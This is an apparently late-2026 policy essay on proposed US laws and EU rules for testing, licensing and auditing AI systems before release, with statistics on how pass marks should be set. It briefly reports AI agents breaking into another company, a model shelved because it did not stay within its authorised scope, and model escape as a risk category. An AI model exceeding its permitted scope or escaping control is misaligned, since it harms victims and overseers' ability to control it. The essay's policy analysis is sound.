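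This is not yet a licence, because the bill bans deployment only when a developer fails to take part in the tests. A developer that complies fully and receives a terrible report may still release the system. The bill also sets no time limit for the tests. But within 360 days the secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, welcomes this deadline as the push that Congress needs. Testing before licensing is sensible, since nobody can set a good pass mark before seeing how real systems score.

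The definitions are less careful. Loss of control includes any case where a system acts against its instructions, which, read literally, covers an invoice agent that pays one invoice it was told to hold. Adverse incidents also include a significant erosion of healthy labour markets, which nobody can measure by running one system in a testbed.

An earlier bill would have created testbeds without requiring anyone to use them. The Office of Senator Luján's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* describes joint facilities, some of them classified, that would combine NIST's experience in AI risk management with the Energy Department's computers and data. That bill dates from 2023 and lapsed when its Congress ended in January 2025. S. 2938 has also made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the original committee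 referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

### The bills of late 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July prompted many new proposals. None had become law by the start of December, and some exist only as outlines.

| Proposal | Who examines the system | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | The developer's refusal to take part or hand over material |
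| American AI Security Act | The NSA | NSA recommendations that the developer has not carried out |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | An emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk |
| National AI Charter Act | The government, in isolated facilities | The lack of a federal charter or of the required test |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The lack of the department's approval |
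| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge's order |

The American AI Security Act would create something close to a licence. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

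The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would license the examiners instead of the models. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. This second check matters because a developer could pass the audit by following a poor framework.

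Two other proposals would require a government check before release as part of a much larger change in the law. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would make AI companies obtain renewable federal charters and send high-risk systems to isolated government facilities for testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further by requiring companies to get permission both to develop and to deploy certain advanced models, and that people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

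Other plans would give NIST a larger role. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal that NIST write the safety standards and that independent auditors check compliance before release. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead the testing itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, uses the same name for a different plan, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

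Democrats won both houses in November, but President Trump has rejected binding rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that supporters of a strict law would struggle to override a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. People also disagree about whether a federal law should override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this override made it harmful on balance. Trahan has since outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may proceed without Obernolte.

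### What already applies

The White House Accord of September is a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control: company measures to monitor models and stop them from hacking, an internal team to check those measures, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord includes no government testing and says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

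State laws are binding but mostly concern paperwork. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, but the auditors will check compliance with the safeguards, not approve individual models.

California has also begun to regulate the auditors. Crowell & Moring report that laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating them. AB 1405, introduced there in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also collect complaints about them. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection gives developers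 a reason to seek certification even without a ban on uncertified models, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a "high-risk" system goes on sale. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. Paying company invoices is not on the list, so the invoice agent would probably need no assessment. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

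Taking part in an EU sandbox does not replace the assessment. Assessors must take the exit report into account favourably, which may speed up their work. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaches during the trial, but it remains liable for damage to others. If the invoice agent had spent six months in a sandbox, its developer could prove that a supervised trial took place and what the supervisors saw, but would still have to show that the agent met the law's requirements.

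### What triggers a test, and what counts as passing

A computing threshold is easy to check before training starts, but it is a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on a large one's answers may do a narrow task nearly as well with far fewer than 10^26 training operations. Revenue is no better as a guide. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That seems to exclude every system in its first year on sale, when people know least about it.

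For the invoice agent, the authority could base the trigger on use, such as the power to pay out more than a set sum without a person's approval. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes mandatory testing and certification for AI systems that act in the physical world, whatever the size of the model. A model that can break into bank networks needs a trigger based on capability, so a law would probably need both kinds.

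Setting the pass mark is both a political and a technical question. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government, not the companies, must set binding standards. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to most of the bills, though it is weakest for narrow products, where the authority can at least count the mistakes.

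Even with an agreed limit, the authority has to decide how many failures to allow in the test. If an agent fails at rate p, the chance that it has no more than c failures in n independent runs is approximately

P(pass) = Σ e^(−np) × (np)^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to c.

Suppose the law allows the invoice agent to pay 1 forged request in 1,000. If the authority demands 3,000 runs without a failure, an agent exactly at the limit passes 5 per cent of the time. That protects customers, but an agent twice as good, which pays 1 in 2,000, passes only 22 per cent of the time. If the authority instead does 30,000 runs and allows up to 20 failures, the agent at the limit passes about 4 per cent of the time and the better one about 92 per cent. Being fair to good developers therefore takes ten times as many runs. An authority that can't afford them must either refuse many good agents or license more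 bad ones.

### Deadlines, appeals and secret evidence

Every deadline needs a rule for what happens when the authority misses it. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer may then release the model. If the NSA could complete 60 reviews a year and developers submitted 100 models, about 40 would reach the market without a completed review. If developers instead had to wait for the review, a short-staffed agency could block a product by doing nothing. One compromise would be to allow a small, supervised release when a review is late.

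While tests are this uncertain, the burden of proof will decide many cases. A licence requires the developer to show that its system is safe enough, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The law firm notes that no recently disclosed incident has reached that level. A few ambiguous test results would rarely be enough for a judge to rule for the government, but they might justify refusing a licence.

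Appeals are difficult if the tests are secret. A developer cannot show that a scoring program was wrong without seeing the case, but the developer could train its next model on any case it sees. The authority could let a security-cleared expert examine the disputed runs, on condition that the expert does not share the material with the developer's engineers. It could also publish each set of cases once it stops using them, along with the number of runs, the permitted failures and the scoring rules. Outsiders could then check old decisions, and developers would learn what kinds of mistake the authority looks for. Even retired cases might have to stay secret if they concern weapons or power grids, and a second cleared laboratory would then have to check those decisions.

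### Small licences, updates and withdrawal

The authority could grant the invoice agent a limited first licence rather than refuse it or release it to every customer. The licence could allow 1 per cent of the expected 10 million tasks a day, with a low limit on each payment. An agent that misdirected 1 payment in 10,000 would then make about ten mistakes a day instead of 1,000. After 30 days without a failure, the authority would have 3 million real cases, about the number of clean runs needed to support a maximum failure rate of 1 in a million. These cases would also include suppliers' reactions, which replaying old letters cannot provide. The evidence is reliable only if the companies notice misdirected payments, so the first customers should be ones that reconcile their accounts daily.

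The American AI Security Act would require a new review after "substantial modifications", and the EU has a similar rule for conformity assessments. The FDA lets makers of AI-based medical devices settle beforehand which changes need a new review, by seeking approval for a plan that states what they will change and how they will test it. The invoice agent's developer could get the same kind of advance approval to update its list of common frauds, provided the new version did at least as well on a fixed set of cases. A switch to another underlying model would need a new application.

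The authority also needs a way to end a licence. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the technical means to shut their systems down. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems offered to third parties, so it would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. A licensing law should also require reports of accidents during testing, since those reports may be the best warning the authority gets before release.

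### Open-weight and foreign models

None of these powers works well on a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot shut down the copies, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards. A licence for open weights is effectively permanent, so the authority would have to test versions of the model altered as a determined user might alter them. S. 2938 treats the release of open weights as deployment and counts anyone who substantially modifies a covered system as a developer. This would reach an American company that adapted a large open model for sale, but would be unlikely to reach an anonymous group that posted an altered copy abroad.

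Foreign developers can publish weights without applying for a US licence. The China FIREWALL Act, another bill by Gottheimer, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private companies could still use them. If a US licence were costly, some companies would probably build their invoice agents on an unlicensed foreign model.

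Licensing how a model is used would solve part of the problem. A bank could refuse payment orders from any agent not licensed to make them, whatever model it ran on, and the authority could test the complete agent even if the model's developer was in China and uncooperative. But criminals who use a downloaded model for hacking will not apply for a licence. The authority can mainly respond to them by testing new open models quickly and warning likely victims. CAISSI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro might help it do this.

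### The release that OpenAI stopped

Tests can stop a release without any licence. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI gave up a commercial release here because of a measured tendency, and it acted faster than most regulators could have. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite the case. But OpenAI chose the test and the threshold, and it was under unusual pressure after its agents had broken into another company. Outsiders could not compare the result with those of models it did release. Another developer with the same result might have released the model.

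A licence might not have led to the same decision. Under S. 2938, OpenAI could have released the model as long as it took part in the programme. The NSA review in Gottheimer's bill covers dangerous capabilities, and a tendency to exceed instructions is not clearly one of them. A law that lists too few risks could officially clear a model that its own developer would have held back.

### The argument over licensing

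*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives the classic argument for acting before release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and the abilities spread quickly. The paper proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement, such as licensing. The incidents of 2026 strengthened part of this argument, because several models did things that their developers had neither intended nor expected. But much of the harm came from models in testing, and a licence to release would not have prevented it.

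Delay is the most obvious drawback. A 60-day review of a better invoice agent means 60 more days with the old one, which may pay more forged invoices. Repairs would be delayed too. The staged licence and the advance approval of planned changes reduce much of this problem for ordinary products. They help less with a model that is dangerous in the hands of even a few people, but the delay may be justified for such a model.

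Critics also fear that licensing would protect large firms. The Amuse on X newsletter argues that a shortage of qualified assessors could keep new laboratories out as effectively as a ban, because a small firm may run out of money while it waits. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending limits exempt small developers from its costliest duty, and a government testbed could also help them. A start-up cannot afford to build a mock company with 300 suppliers, but it could use the authority's for a fee that rose with revenue. This would work only if the authority had enough staff to avoid long waits.

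The objection that a licence gives false assurance is harder to answer. Suppose an unlicensed agent pays 2 forged requests in 1,000, and a clerk's check stops half of them. The company loses money on 1 in 1,000. If licensing halves the agent's error rate but the company then drops the check, it still loses money on 1 in 1,000. The authority could print the measured limits on the certificate and make the clerk's check a condition of the licence, but some customers would still read "licensed" as "safe", as people do with other products.

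Licensing also gives officials power over companies that they may want to reward or punish for other reasons, though they already have such power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and that the government lifted them on 30 June. A statute with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would restrain officials more than an export order does, but only if it also limited their existing powers, as Anthropic's draft does by barring every other federal agency from suspending a model. Developers can also capture the process. Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted, and it chose a threshold that no known incident has met.

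### Assessors, courts and disclosure

Accredited private assessors are the main alternative to a government testbed. OpenAI supports mandatory outside review, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Assessors can hire faster than a government and don't have to wait for an appropriation. Gottheimer objects that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Assessors also depend on the firms they judge. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. Even under that condition, an evaluator may want the developer to hire it again the next year. The Commerce Department could reduce the problem by assigning assessors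 itself and paying them from a common fund.

Private assessors would also face every technical problem described so far. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A government could build and validate one environment and let accredited firms run the tests in it, so that their results are comparable.

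Liability lets courts deal with harm after it happens. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed letting victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want a general duty of care for AI firms. This suits the invoice agent fairly well, because a company knows how much money it lost and to whom. It works badly for disasters. A developer with assets A that causes harm L with probability p can expect to pay at most

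p × min(L, A).

If an accident would cost $500 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million. A developer worth $50 billion would expect to pay only $50 million, so it has too little reason to spend more on prevention.

Disclosure is the cheapest alternative, and the one state legislatures have mostly chosen. It requires no pass mark and lets outside researchers find faults in a developer's tests. An accounts manager cannot do much with a 200-page report on a model, but her company's bank or insurer could employ someone to read it and refuse to cover an agent with poor results.
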